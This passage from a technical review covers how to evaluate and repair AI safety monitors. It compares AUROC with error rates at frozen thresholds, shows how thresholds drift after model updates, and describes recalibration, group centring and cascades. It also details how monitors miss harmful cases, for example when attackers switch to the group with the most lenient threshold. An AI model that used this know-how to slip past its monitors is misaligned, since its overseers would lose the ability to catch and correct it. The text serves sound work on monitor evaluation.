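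But the joint monitor's TPR at the 10% budget ranged from 0% to 96% across the ten possible choices of attempt. That range is too wide for AgentDojo to show how well such a monitor would do on single runs. Gao had also planned for at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt but got 38, so he labels the test as having insufficient support. Two more cases would have barely narrowed the 95% interval, which is 0.6% to 18% for 2 hits out of 38.

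An alarm can have the right unit and still come too late. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied language models that get stuck repeating themselves in a loop until they hit the length limit. They set each probe's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in the validation data triggered an alarm, then checked whether the alarms came before the loop began.

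The response-level AUROC uses the highest token score in each response, wherever that token is. A rule that flags only the last token of a response that hit the length limit therefore gets an almost perfect AUROC, although it can never give a warning. For real probes on the open model Apertus-8B, the AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as large a share of the last 256 tokens before the loop as the probe at the worst layer.

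De Negri and colleagues also ranked 27 probes by their validation scores. The ranking by AUROC agreed only weakly with how much of that 256-token window the probes flagged on test data (a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). Ranking the probes by how much of the window they flagged on validation data raised the correlation to 0.94. At one layer, choosing by AUROC would have selected a probe that flagged less than a third as much of the window as the best one.

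The best probe's advantage is smaller in practice than the ratio suggests. It also flagged more tokens long before the loop, and it barely raised the share of responses whose first alarm came before the loop. If the first alarm stops the model, later flags have no effect.

### A lower AUROC with a better alarm

Gao also made AUROC and alarm quality move in opposite directions on the refusal benchmark by retraining the activation probe to maximise only the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0% and 10%.

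| | Original training | Training for FPRs up to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.934 | 0.918 |
| FPR at the 10% budget | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| TPR at the 10% budget | 77.8% | 81.1% |

The new probe caught more refusals with fewer false alarms, yet a developer choosing by AUROC would have rejected it. This can happen because AUROC averages the detection rate over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, and a monitor with this budget never operates in the nine tenths of that range above 10%. Suppose monitor A catches 40% of harmful cases at every FPR up to 10% and all of them at higher FPRs, while monitor B catches 80% up to 10% and 90% above it. Monitor A's AUROC is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.94 and monitor B's is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89, even though monitor B catches twice as many harmful cases at any budget up to 10%.

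This example shows that the reversal can happen, but it doesn't establish a better way to train probes. Gao had already seen the test results when he tried the method, and he calls it exploratory. When he trained a second version for the 5% budget, TPR fell from 71.9% to 57.4%. One possible reason is that training for such a narrow range relies on few benign examples, so the probe fits their peculiarities. Having few benign examples also makes a strict threshold hard to set.

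### The case for AUROC

AUROC is still useful for testing whether a model's activations contain a usable signal at all. Researchers can use it to compare layers or probe designs before anyone has chosen a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't distort the comparison.

In Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fine-tuning often lowered the old probe's AUROC. New probes trained on the updated model's activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was still there, but the old probe was using the wrong direction to detect it. Error rates at a frozen threshold could not have shown this, because they would have been bad whether the information had disappeared, its direction had changed, or every score had merely risen.

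Judging monitors only by their alarms can also lead someone to reject a probe that ranks prompts well. Kramár and colleagues compared 16 classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates, with the probes' thresholds fixed on validation data. The attention-trained probe with a hard maximum came second to last, with an error of 21.9%, against 2.6% for the probe they selected. But it ranked long prompts well, and most of its false alarms on them disappeared with a stricter threshold, as described earlier.

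AUROC can also be measured fairly precisely on a modest test set, because it uses every pair of benign and harmful inputs. With 302 of each, an AUROC of 0.957 has a standard error of about 0.009. The TPR at a 1% FPR is measured less precisely on the same data, because its threshold depends on the three highest benign scores.

Finally, a first filter can be useful even with many false alarms, so a much larger part of the ROC curve matters for it. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues catch far more high-stakes cases at FPRs of 20% to 40% than at lower rates. At those rates, the filter would also send at least a fifth of harmless traffic to the second, more compute-intensive check, so the savings depend on how much compute that check uses.

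All these arguments take the target as fixed, and a score that ranks cases well for one target may rank them badly for another.

### What resetting a threshold requires

A high AUROC doesn't help a developer find the right threshold for an alarm. If the probe ranks inputs well, the developer can fix a bad threshold later without changing the probe, but still has to work out where the new threshold should go.

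The developer must first discover that the old threshold has failed. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* describes failures after updates as invisible unless someone measures the monitor's performance again. A rise in alarms might prompt a check, but a fall in detection probably won't, because nobody is told about the cases the monitor missed.

Then the developer needs benign cases from the new traffic, grouped by the unit in which an alarm has consequences. Cases that only resemble the new traffic may not be close enough. Gao set his thresholds on 100 AgentDojo cases with the same agent and the same kind of attack as the test cases, and the FPR was still nearly twice the 10% limit. A developer who resets a threshold with last month's tasks may do no better.

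A developer can set the FPR using only benign cases, but needs harmful cases to measure the TPR. Showing with 95% confidence that a new threshold catches at least 80% of harmful cases takes at least 14 independent harmful cases, and more if the monitor misses any of them. These cases must also resemble the attacks the monitor will face, and after a shift such examples are often the hardest to get.

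Even a perfectly placed threshold can't improve how well the highest scores separate harmful prompts from benign ones. In the WildJailbreak test from *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, the oracle threshold raised detection from 3% to 25%. That made resetting the threshold worthwhile, but three quarters of the harmful prompts would still have passed.

Resetting the alarm threshold also takes more data when fewer false alarms are allowed. If a monitor that stops an agent may interrupt only 1% of honest work, each reset takes at least 299 independent benign tasks, all run from start to finish on the current version of the model.

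## Which metric reveals which failure

A developer should check that the threshold is what failed before collecting hundreds of benign tasks to reset it. No single metric is enough to check this, because each is sensitive to only some failures. In the table, "yes" means the metric directly tests for the failure. "Partly" means the failure can change the metric, but so can other problems. "No" means the metric can look normal even when the failure is severe.

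| Metric | Lost ranking | Poor separation at low FPR | Miscalibration | Moved threshold | Wrong alarm unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Partial or log-scaled AUROC | partly | yes | no | no | no |
| TPR at a fixed FPR, threshold from the test data | partly | yes | no | no | no |
| FPR and TPR at a frozen threshold | partly | partly | no | yes | no |
| Calibration error | partly | no | yes | partly | no |
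| Recalibration slope | partly | no | partly | partly | no |
| F1 gap between frozen and oracle thresholds | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Precision | partly | partly | no | partly | no |
| Share of benign episodes with an alarm | partly | no | no | partly | yes |

The last column covers evaluations that count errors per call even though each alarm stops a whole episode. Every row but the last assumes per-call counting. Precision and F1 also change with the base rate, even if the monitor works as before.

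### Partial and log-scaled AUROC

Partial AUROC averages the TPR only over FPRs from 0 to a limit β:

partial AUROC = (1/β) ∫ TPR(f) df, for f from 0 to β

Here TPR(f) is the TPR at an FPR of f. Log-scaled AUROC gives equal weight to every tenfold increase in the FPR:

log-scaled AUROC = (1/ln(b/a)) ∫ TPR(f)/f df, for f from a to b

He et al. use a = 0.1% and b = 10%. This gives FPRs between 0.1% and 1% half of the total weight, compared with about a tenth in a partial AUROC up to 10% FPR.

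The three versions of AUROC give very different numbers for the same scores. If benign scores follow N(0, 1) and harmful scores follow N(3, 1), the AUROC is 0.983, the partial AUROC up to 10% is 0.88 and the log-scaled AUROC is 0.74. Random scores get 0.5, 0.05 and 0.02, so a log-scaled AUROC of 0.20 is poor but well above chance.

The choice of metric can also change which probe looks best. On six sets of general high-stakes conversations, He and colleagues' new method had the highest average AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B, at 95.7%, but its log-scaled AUROC averaged 66.5%, below the attention probe's 69.7%.

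He and colleagues prefer the log-scaled version to the TPR at a single FPR, which they consider too sensitive to noise. But averaging over a range doesn't make up for having too little data. One of their six test sets, MTS Dialog, contains only 86 conversations, so a single false alarm puts the FPR at 1.2% or more. Over half of the log-scaled range lies below that rate, where the result depends mainly on how many harmful conversations outscore the highest benign one. Two probes scored 100% on this set, which is weak evidence about their performance at an FPR of 0.1%.

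### The trap in "TPR at 1% FPR"

Many papers report a "TPR at 1% FPR", which sounds like the performance of a working alarm. Often, the researchers calculated it like this:

1. Score every case in the test set.
2. Find the threshold that 1% of the benign test cases reach.
3. Report the share of harmful test cases that reach it.

The FPR is 1% by construction, because the threshold came from the same benign cases. If a shift adds 100 to every score, the threshold also rises by 100 and the TPR stays the same. TPR at 1% FPR is therefore a ranking metric, a single point on the ROC curve, and does not detect threshold failure. In the earlier worked example, TPR at 5% FPR would have stayed at 91% while the FPR at the frozen threshold rose to 26%.

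He and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues report results at a 1% FPR using thresholds chosen on the test data. This is reasonable for comparing how well probes separate two classes, but a deployed monitor may not have the same error rates, because its threshold must be set before the traffic arrives. If every FPR in a results table is almost exactly 1.0%, the thresholds probably came from the test data.

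FPRs vary much more when the threshold is actually frozen. With a 1% target, the FPR at least doubled in 10 of Shire and Kim's 18 main comparisons and at least halved in one.

An evaluation can report both kinds of result. *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026), a study of hidden watermarks in AI-generated images, first measures how separable the scores are by setting a separate threshold for each test condition at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). It then sets one threshold per model variant on clean images from a single condition and keeps it fixed. With these fixed thresholds, the median FPR across 147 held-out conditions was 0.4% and the highest was 4.0%. The FPR was at most 1% in 103 of those conditions.

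Separate thresholds for separate test sets cause a related problem. In their chemical-weapons tests, He and colleagues compared the same harmful requests with several kinds of benign text, one kind at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's log-scaled AUROC was 99.9% against exam questions and 68.0% against chemistry questions from real chatbot users. Each score was calculated as if the probe could have a different threshold for each kind of benign text, but a deployed monitor would normally use one threshold for all text.

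### Pooled and within-group AUROC

A monitor can rank cases perfectly within each group and still have no single threshold that works for every group. Suppose each of two groups contains one benign case and one harmful case.

| Group | Benign score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 |

The AUROC is 1.0 within each group. Pooling the groups gives four harmful-benign pairs. The harmful case scores higher in three of them (2 against 1, 4 against 1 and 4 against 3) and lower in one (2 against 3), so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful case at 2 also flags the benign case at 3.

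*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula for this effect:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

Here λ is the share of harmful-benign pairs in which both cases come from the same group. In the example, λ is ½, the within-group AUROC is 1 and the between-group AUROC is ½, which again gives 0.75.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five probes on a broad set of harmful and harmless requests, where their AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999. On 70 pairs that matched a harmful request with a harmless counterpart, the pooled AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, although the probes often still scored the harmful request higher than its counterpart. With their thresholds unchanged, the probes flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing new thresholds on matched training pairs still left a cross-validated error of 23% to 33%, so moving a single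 threshold was not enough.

Pooling can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose group A has nine benign cases and one harmful case, and group B has one benign case and nine harmful ones. A monitor gives every case in A a score of 0 and every case in B a score of 1. Of the 100 harmful-benign pairs, it ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and the other 18 are ties, which count as one half each. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but the AUROC within each group is 0.50, no better than chance.

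*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) evaluates predictors of whether an AI agent's run will fail. A predictor that used only task difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but its AUROC within tasks was exactly 0.5 because it gave every run of a task the same score. Predictors that used the agent's early steps had pooled AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.752 but only 0.498 to 0.542 within tasks. Alarms based on them would mostly pick out hard tasks and give almost no information about which runs of a given task were going wrong.

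Adding easy benign cases inflates a pooled AUROC too. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an example from the Murchison goldfields, where distance to the nearest geological fault predicts gold deposits with an AUROC of 0.89. No deposit is more than 17.9 km from a fault, but the map includes places as far as 128.9 km away, which are trivial to rule out. A smaller map would usually give a lower AUROC with the same predictor. Ordinary chats have the same effect in a test of a misuse monitor.

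The mix of groups can change which of two monitors has the higher AUROC. Suppose monitor X has an AUROC of 0.99 against ordinary benign prompts and 0.65 against harmless prompts that sound harmful, while monitor Y has 0.95 and 0.80. If 5% of benign prompts sound harmful, X has the higher pooled AUROC (0.973 to 0.943), but if 40% do, Y has the higher one (0.890 to 0.854). *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) proves that the difference between two pooled AUROCs is a weighted average of the differences for each combination of harmful and benign groups, so a monitor with the higher AUROC in every combination also has the higher pooled AUROC, whatever the mix.

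To measure within-group ranking, a test set needs several cases per group, with both labels. If every group contains a single case, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no information about within-group ranking. Even a designed experiment may have few same-group pairs. When *Measuring the Wrong Thing* compared successful and failed jailbreak attacks, only 15.4% of the 1,971 pairs used the same kind of disguise. The AUROC was 0.220 across all pairs and 0.323 among same-disguise pairs. The ranking was therefore reversed even among attacks with the same kind of disguise, but differences between disguises exaggerated the reversal in the pooled AUROC.

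### Precision when harm is rare

A reviewer who opens an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on both error rates and on the base rate π:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose 1,000 of a million cases are harmful and the monitor catches 90% of them, or 900. At a 1% FPR it also flags 9,990 benign cases, so about 8% of its alarms are real. At a 26% FPR, the rate after the shift in the worked example, it flags 259,740 benign cases and only about 0.3% of its alarms are real.

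On a balanced benchmark, the same monitor would have a precision of 99% at a 1% FPR. To forecast precision in use, developers should calculate it from the measured TPR and FPR for a range of plausible base rates.

Precision can be low even on benchmarks. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) examined 510 alarms from agent monitors across four combinations of dataset and monitor. It reported that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms fell on safe trajectories, meaning records of runs in which the agent did nothing unsafe.

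The paper calls this a high false-positive rate (FPR), but it is the share of alarms that are false, or one minus precision. The two can differ greatly. Suppose half of all alarms are false and the true-positive rate is 80%. The FPR is 8.9% if 10% of the runs are unsafe, but 80% if half of them are, in which case the monitor is no better than random flagging.

True and false alarms also had overlapping scores, so raising the cutoff would not have separated them cleanly. This is a ranking failure among the alarms, but the monitors may rank the full set of runs much better, because that set also includes the safe runs they scored low. Those easy cases raise the overall AUROC.

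### Reading the F1 gap and the slope

The F1 gap compares the frozen threshold with the best available one, but it needs a baseline, such as the F1 of a monitor that flags everything. That F1 is 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of cases that are harmful, so it is 0.667 when half are harmful. In the class-balanced WildJailbreak comparison described earlier, the frozen threshold's F1 of 0.420 was below this baseline, and the oracle threshold's F1 of 0.725 was only 0.058 above it.

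If only the base rate changes, the F1-optimal threshold usually moves, so a gap in F1 can appear between the frozen and oracle thresholds even though the frozen threshold keeps its TPR and FPR. Comparing the TPRs and FPRs of the two thresholds avoids this problem.

The recalibration slope can fail to reveal a moved threshold. When every score in the worked example rose by 1, only the intercept changed, so evaluators should report both the slope and the intercept.

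### Sample sizes and intervals

A rate means little without the counts behind it. An FPR of 1% has these approximate 95% intervals, depending on the number of independent benign cases:

| Benign cases | False alarms | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 6,000 | 60 | 0.8% to 1.3% |

Shire and Kim measured each FPR on 2,000 or 6,000 benign prompts, enough to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%. With 200 prompts, the same doubling could easily be chance. If a monitor raises no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence limit on its FPR is roughly three divided by the number of benign prompts.

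The TPR needs its own confidence interval because harmful cases are usually scarcer than benign ones. Catching 18 of 20 harmful cases gives a 95% interval of 68% to 99%, while catching 90 of 100 gives 82% to 95%. Estimating AUROC within each group also takes more data than estimating a pooled AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.10 with 10 harmful and 10 benign cases in a group, and about 0.045 with 50 of each. Smaller groups can reveal a collapse in AUROC but not a moderate decline.

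These figures assume independent cases. If cases come in clusters of k and the correlation within a cluster is ρ, the effective sample size is approximately

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose 2,000 calls come from 100 episodes of 20 calls each, and alarms within an episode have a correlation of 0.3. The calls then carry about as much information as 300 independent ones. In an extreme case, *Measuring the Wrong Thing* reports 23 outcome AUROCs across models and attacks, all of which reuse a pool of 200 base requests. The paper estimates that the 23 results are equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, so it does not treat the number that point in the same direction as a statistical test.

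A bootstrap can account for clusters if the evaluator resamples whole clusters instead of single cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues resampled episodes, and Gao resampled medical specialties to compare the joint monitor with the text monitor on the high-stakes benchmark. At the 5% FPR budget, the joint monitor's TPR was 26 percentage points higher than the text monitor's, with a 95% interval of 15 to 43. At the 10% budget, it was 8 points higher, with an interval of −2 to 22, so that difference could be due to chance.

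An evaluator who freezes a threshold should report how many benign control cases were used to set it and how many other cases were used to test it. A confidence interval for performance at that threshold requires resampling only the test data. To show how much the whole procedure would vary across repetitions, the evaluator should also resample the benign control cases and set a new threshold each time.

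### A diagnostic order

When a monitor fails on new data, the order of the checks matters because a later result can be misleading without the earlier ones. For example, a small gap between frozen and oracle thresholds is reassuring only if the monitor still ranks examples well.

1. Measure the AUROC within each group of similar cases, such as one topic, language or length range. If it has fallen towards 0.5 in some group, the ranking has failed there and no threshold will restore it. If it is high in every group but the pooled AUROC is much lower, the groups' scores have moved apart.
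2. Compare the frozen threshold with an oracle threshold at the target FPR. If the frozen threshold misses the target but the oracle has an acceptable TPR, the threshold has moved. Shire and Kim's worst update belongs here. If even the oracle has a low TPR, the problem is poor separation among the highest scores, which partial or log-scaled AUROC can confirm.
3. Check calibration if anyone uses the scores as probabilities. First correct for any known change in the base rate, then look at the intercept, slope and calibration error.
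4. Count alarms in the unit where they have a cost. The probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* would have passed a per-call check of its frozen threshold, yet it raised an alarm in most of the episodes in which the agent kept the secret.

A developer who has only benign episodes from the new data can still measure the FPR at the frozen threshold and the share of episodes with an alarm, but the other checks need labelled harmful cases.

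## Repairs and what each can fix

If those checks show that only the threshold or the calibration has failed, a developer can keep the probe and change how the monitor uses its scores. If the ranking has failed, the developer needs separate adjustments for separate groups of cases, a new probe, or a second classifier.

### One map for all scores, or one per group

The simplest repairs pass every score through the same strictly increasing function. This leaves the ROC curve unchanged, and so the AUROC, as shown earlier. For any threshold on the new scores, some threshold on the old scores flags the same cases. A developer can therefore find the limit of these repairs in advance by measuring the TPR of an oracle threshold at an acceptable FPR. If that threshold catches only 25% of harmful cases, no repair of this kind will catch more at the same FPR.

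Using a different function for each group avoids this limit. The order within each group stays the same, but the order of cases from different groups can change. In the earlier example with scores of 1 and 2 in group A and 3 and 4 in group B, subtracting 2 from every score in group B raises the pooled AUROC from 0.75 to 1.

| Repair | Data needed from the new traffic | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
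| Resetting the threshold | Benign cases | The FPR |
| Platt scaling | Labelled benign and harmful cases | Calibration, and any threshold stated as a probability |
| Centring by group | Benign cases from every group, and the group of each new case | Ranking between groups |
| Retraining the probe | Labelled benign and harmful cases | Ranking, including within groups |
| Cascade | Labelled cases to set two cutoffs | Ranking among the cases sent to the second classifier |

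### Resetting the threshold

After a model update, the developer can reset the threshold by running the old control prompts through the new model and reapplying the quantile rule. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored benign prompts in nine comparisons, and the average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Detection still depends on how well the new scores separate harmful prompts from benign ones. In their worst update, from the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version, the frozen threshold caught 79% of harmful prompts but flagged 15% of benign ones. The reset threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update.

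The same stored prompts can be used to tell when a reset is needed. Shire and Kim counted how many of them reached the old threshold before and after each update, and checked whether the count had doubled or halved. Over 156 comparisons at different layers, this check detected 94% of the cases in which the FPR on other benign prompts had doubled or halved, and gave a false alarm in 11% of the rest. A check for a large drop in AUROC detected only 2% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved.

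Stored prompts are a poor choice for setting a threshold when the traffic has changed. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, the threshold with a target FPR of 1% had an actual FPR of 1.2% on the original data but 0.2% on WildJailbreak, where it caught only 3% of harmful prompts, compared with the oracle's 25%. The threshold was too strict because WildJailbreak's benign prompts rarely score as high as the original ones. Resetting it on fresh benign prompts from the new source would have lowered it. The developer needs enough of these prompts to meet the minimum sample sizes given earlier.

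A developer can reset several thresholds together, such as one for review and one for blocking. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes how to do this for security classifiers. At each release, the developer replaces every raw score with the FPR that a threshold at that score would have, estimated from benign samples only. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never changes direction, smooths the result. A rule such as "flag at a 1% FPR" can then stay the same across releases. The new scores don't give the probability of harm, which also depends on how harmful cases score.

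### Platt scaling

Platt scaling turns a score s into a probability with two fitted numbers:

Pr(harmful | s) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·s + c)))

The developer chooses the a and c that make the labels of a calibration set most likely, which is logistic regression with the score as its only input. If s is already on the log-odds scale, a and c are the recalibration slope and intercept from earlier. The calibration set must contain both classes, because with benign cases alone the best fit pushes every probability towards 0. If its base rate differs from that of the traffic, the developer has to correct the odds afterwards.

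*Measuring the Wrong Thing* tests how well such a correction transfers by fitting it on 30% of the held-out original data, freezing it and applying it to every shifted dataset.

| Test data | Slope before | Slope after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 0.545 | 1.019 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.508 | 0.994 | 0.366 | 0.146 |
| Paraphrases | 0.320 | 0.626 | 0.203 | 0.065 |
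| English round-trip translation | 0.761 | 1.488 | 0.041 | 0.171 |
| Chinese | 0.434 | 0.847 | 0.247 | 0.138 |
| French | 0.419 | 0.819 | 0.232 | 0.123 |

The correction fixed calibration on the original data and improved it on most of the other datasets, but made it four times worse on the re-translated English prompts. The slope roughly doubled on every shifted dataset, so the correction must have multiplied all log-odds by about 0.51, which probably explains the mixed results. That factor suited the original scores, which were too extreme. The re-translated prompts needed a factor of 0.76, so the correction made their scores too moderate. The paraphrases needed 0.32, so their scores stayed too extreme.

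Recalibration also led to a better threshold. On WildJailbreak, the cutoff chosen on the recalibrated original data reached an F1 of 0.667 without any WildJailbreak labels, compared with 0.559 for the old cutoff of 0.5 and 0.678 for the oracle. Since recalibration can't change the ranking, the whole gain comes from the better cutoff. Some of the apparent damage from the shift was therefore present before it, because 0.5 was an arbitrary cutoff for an uncalibrated score.

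Platt scaling helped little where probe scores no longer separated the classes by rank. On prompts with both classes encoded, the ECE fell but stayed between 0.24 and 0.40, and the slopes stayed near zero.

With very few labels, a developer can leave the slope a unchanged and fit only the offset c, which amounts to moving the threshold. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests this on probes that predict whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probes were trained on balanced data, but in seven of the twelve test settings only 13% to 29% of cases were positive. In those seven settings, the old threshold's accuracy was on average 23 percentage points below the oracle threshold's, and refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 93% of the gap.

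Accuracy depended on the choice of objective. In one setting, using the eight labels to fit c gave 86% accuracy, while using them to maximise TPR minus FPR gave 70%. But even the oracle was at most 2.8 points more accurate than always answering "not ready". The eight labels mainly corrected for positive cases being rarer. This repaired the threshold, but it is weak evidence that the repaired detector is useful.

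### Centring scores by group

If scores rank well within each language but sit higher in some languages than in others, the developer can subtract a group average:

new score = s − m_g

Here m_g is the average benign score in group g. A single threshold on the new scores is the same as a separate threshold for each group on the old ones.

The average subtracted from each group's scores should come from benign cases, because an average over all traffic also depends on the share of harmful cases in the group. Suppose benign scores follow N(0, 1) and harmful scores follow N(3, 1) in both groups, so nothing needs correcting. If 10% of cases in one group and 50% in the other are harmful, the overall averages are 0.3 and 1.5. Subtracting them would lower scores in the second group by 1.2 more than in the first, and the monitor would miss more of the second group's harmful cases.

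Centring removes only the differences between groups. When *Measuring the Wrong Thing* centred the scores within each of the five kinds of jailbreak disguise, the AUROC for attack success rose only from 0.220 to 0.333, so the ranking stayed reversed.

The monitor also has to identify each case's group when the case arrives. It can detect a prompt's language or count its tokens, but it can't directly check whether an alarming question comes from a novelist or an attacker. If users can change their group, for example by switching languages, attackers will look for the group with the most lenient threshold. Each group also needs its own control data, so at a 5% FPR target with 95% confidence, ten languages require at least 590 benign cases instead of 59.

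### Rescaling the probe's inputs

Many probes standardise each number in the activation before weighting it, by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. After a shift, the developer can recompute these statistics on new data and keep the weights. This needs no labels, but the result depends heavily on the mix of classes in the new data.

When Shire and Kim recomputed the statistics on data that was half harmful, like the probe's training data, the FPR returned to 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. On traffic that was 1% harmful, the FPR was 5 to 24 times its target, worse than with no repair in eight of nine comparisons. The average lay midway between the two classes in the training data but lies close to the benign centre in mostly benign traffic, so subtracting it raises every score by about half the distance between the classes. In the example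 with means of 0 and 3, scores rise by 1.5, which turns a 1% FPR into 20%.

Unlike rescaling the final score, rescaling inputs can also change the ranking, because new standard deviations change how much each feature counts. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this effect in lie detection. They trained small neural-network probes on replies from four language models, some of which were told to lie about simple facts. With the most data and access, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.99 on lies of this kind and 0.67 on three new kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question.

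Goyal and colleagues then scored the new datasets twice, once with the old feature statistics and once with statistics from each new dataset. The AUROC differed by at most 0.014 for one kind of lie. For the others, it differed by up to 0.03 or 0.04 on average, and by 0.11 for one language model. These changes are too small to close a gap of 0.32, so most of the failure must come from what the probes had learned to detect.

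### Retraining on target examples

When a probe's weights point in the wrong direction, the developer needs labelled examples from the new traffic, but a few can be enough. The clearest evidence comes from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, who studied probes for high-stakes conversations. They report that 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. With 256 examples, the probe ranked conversations better than Llama-3.3-70B did when prompted to judge them.

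McKenzie and colleagues took the probe trained on synthetic text and trained it for 20 more passes over the new examples, half of them high-stakes. This worked better than training on the new examples alone, even with 256 of them, so the synthetic data was still useful. Because the mean is over separate datasets, the gain is in ranking within each one, which neither a new threshold nor centring could have produced.

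The extra examples came from the same datasets as the test cases, and GPT-4o labelled both, so a developer labelling this month's traffic to prepare for next month's may gain less. The comparison with Llama-3.3-70B is uneven because that model got no target examples to learn from. The researchers measured the gain in AUROC, so the effect on detection at a 1% FPR is unknown.

Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection probes, however, started with an AUROC far below 0.91 on the new data, and training on more of the original kind of lie didn't help. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, the AUROC on the original lies kept rising while the average on new kinds slowly fell. Extra labels therefore have to come from the new traffic. The study did not retrain on the new lies, so it is not known how many labels it would take to repair an AUROC of 0.67.

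Retraining a probe helps little if the old probe still ranks inputs well. When Shire and Kim trained new probes after their model updates, AUROC typically rose by only about 0.002, because the old probes had lost almost none of their ranking accuracy.

Developers can also try to repair a probe after a model update without labels, using a method called realignment. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns a function that converts new activations into old ones, and feeds the converted activations to the old probe. Shire and Kim note that in the earlier benchmark where fine-tuning often damaged the ranking, realignment repaired all 111 stale probes tested. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or got above 0.70.

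Realignment doesn't reliably repair the threshold. In Shire and Kim's own tests, it preserved the ranking every time, but the FPR was often off target by more than a factor of 1.5. This happened in all 27 comparisons when the conversion was learned by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, and in 13 when the conversion could only rotate or reflect the activations. After realignment or retraining, the developer has to set the threshold again, using benign cases that weren't used in the repair.

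### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade leaves the easy cases to the probe and sends the rest to a slower classifier. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, the probe's score is compared with two cutoffs:

1. At or below the lower cutoff, the system treats the prompt as benign.
2. At or above the upper cutoff, it treats the prompt as an attack.
3. Between them, a prompted language model decides.

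Sending some prompts to a language model can improve the ranking, because the model may detect differences that the probe misses. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe (2.64%) or Flash (2.04%) alone. Sending many more made the error rise again, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash on prompts with extreme scores. A cascade could also beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, though that cascade probably defers fewer or shorter prompts, since sending Flash 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as sending it all of them.

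The error bars of most of these systems overlap, so their exact order is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues drew the cost curves by trying many cutoffs on the test data and plotting the results. The curves show what a cascade could achieve with well-placed cutoffs, but not whether cutoffs chosen in advance would stay well placed.

McKenzie and colleagues instead chose the uncertain cases by rank. They took the k% of conversations that the probe scored closest to the median, had a language model score them too, and averaged the two scores. Averaging in a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B improved the ranking even though that model alone did worse than the probe, so the two must have made different mistakes. Adding a second monitor doesn't always help, though. In the agent experiment described earlier, text checks added nothing to the probe.

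Choosing cases by rank gives the same selection when every score shifts by the same amount. But the median is a sensible centre only when about half the cases are harmful, as in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets. If 1% are harmful and scores follow the usual example, the 10% of cases closest to the median score between about −0.1 and 0.1. Nearly all of them are ordinary harmless conversations, and the language model would never receive the borderline ones.

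Fixed cutoffs don't have that problem, but they can drift like any other threshold. For example, benign scores might follow N(0, 1) and harmful scores N(3, 1), with cutoffs at 1.4 and 3.

| | Benign cases sent to the language model | Benign cases flagged by the probe alone | Harmful cases passed by the probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 8% | 0.1% | 5% |
| All scores up by 1 | 32% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
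| All scores down by 1 | 0.8% | less than 0.01% | 27% |

A rise in scores is hard to overlook because it quadruples the language model's workload. A fall is more dangerous because more than a quarter of harmful cases pass without review, while the workload drops to a tenth of its previous level, which can look like an improvement. A better language model can't help with cases it never receives. The developer can reset the upper cutoff and predict the workload with only fresh benign cases, but needs harmful cases from the new traffic to measure how many score below the lower cutoff.
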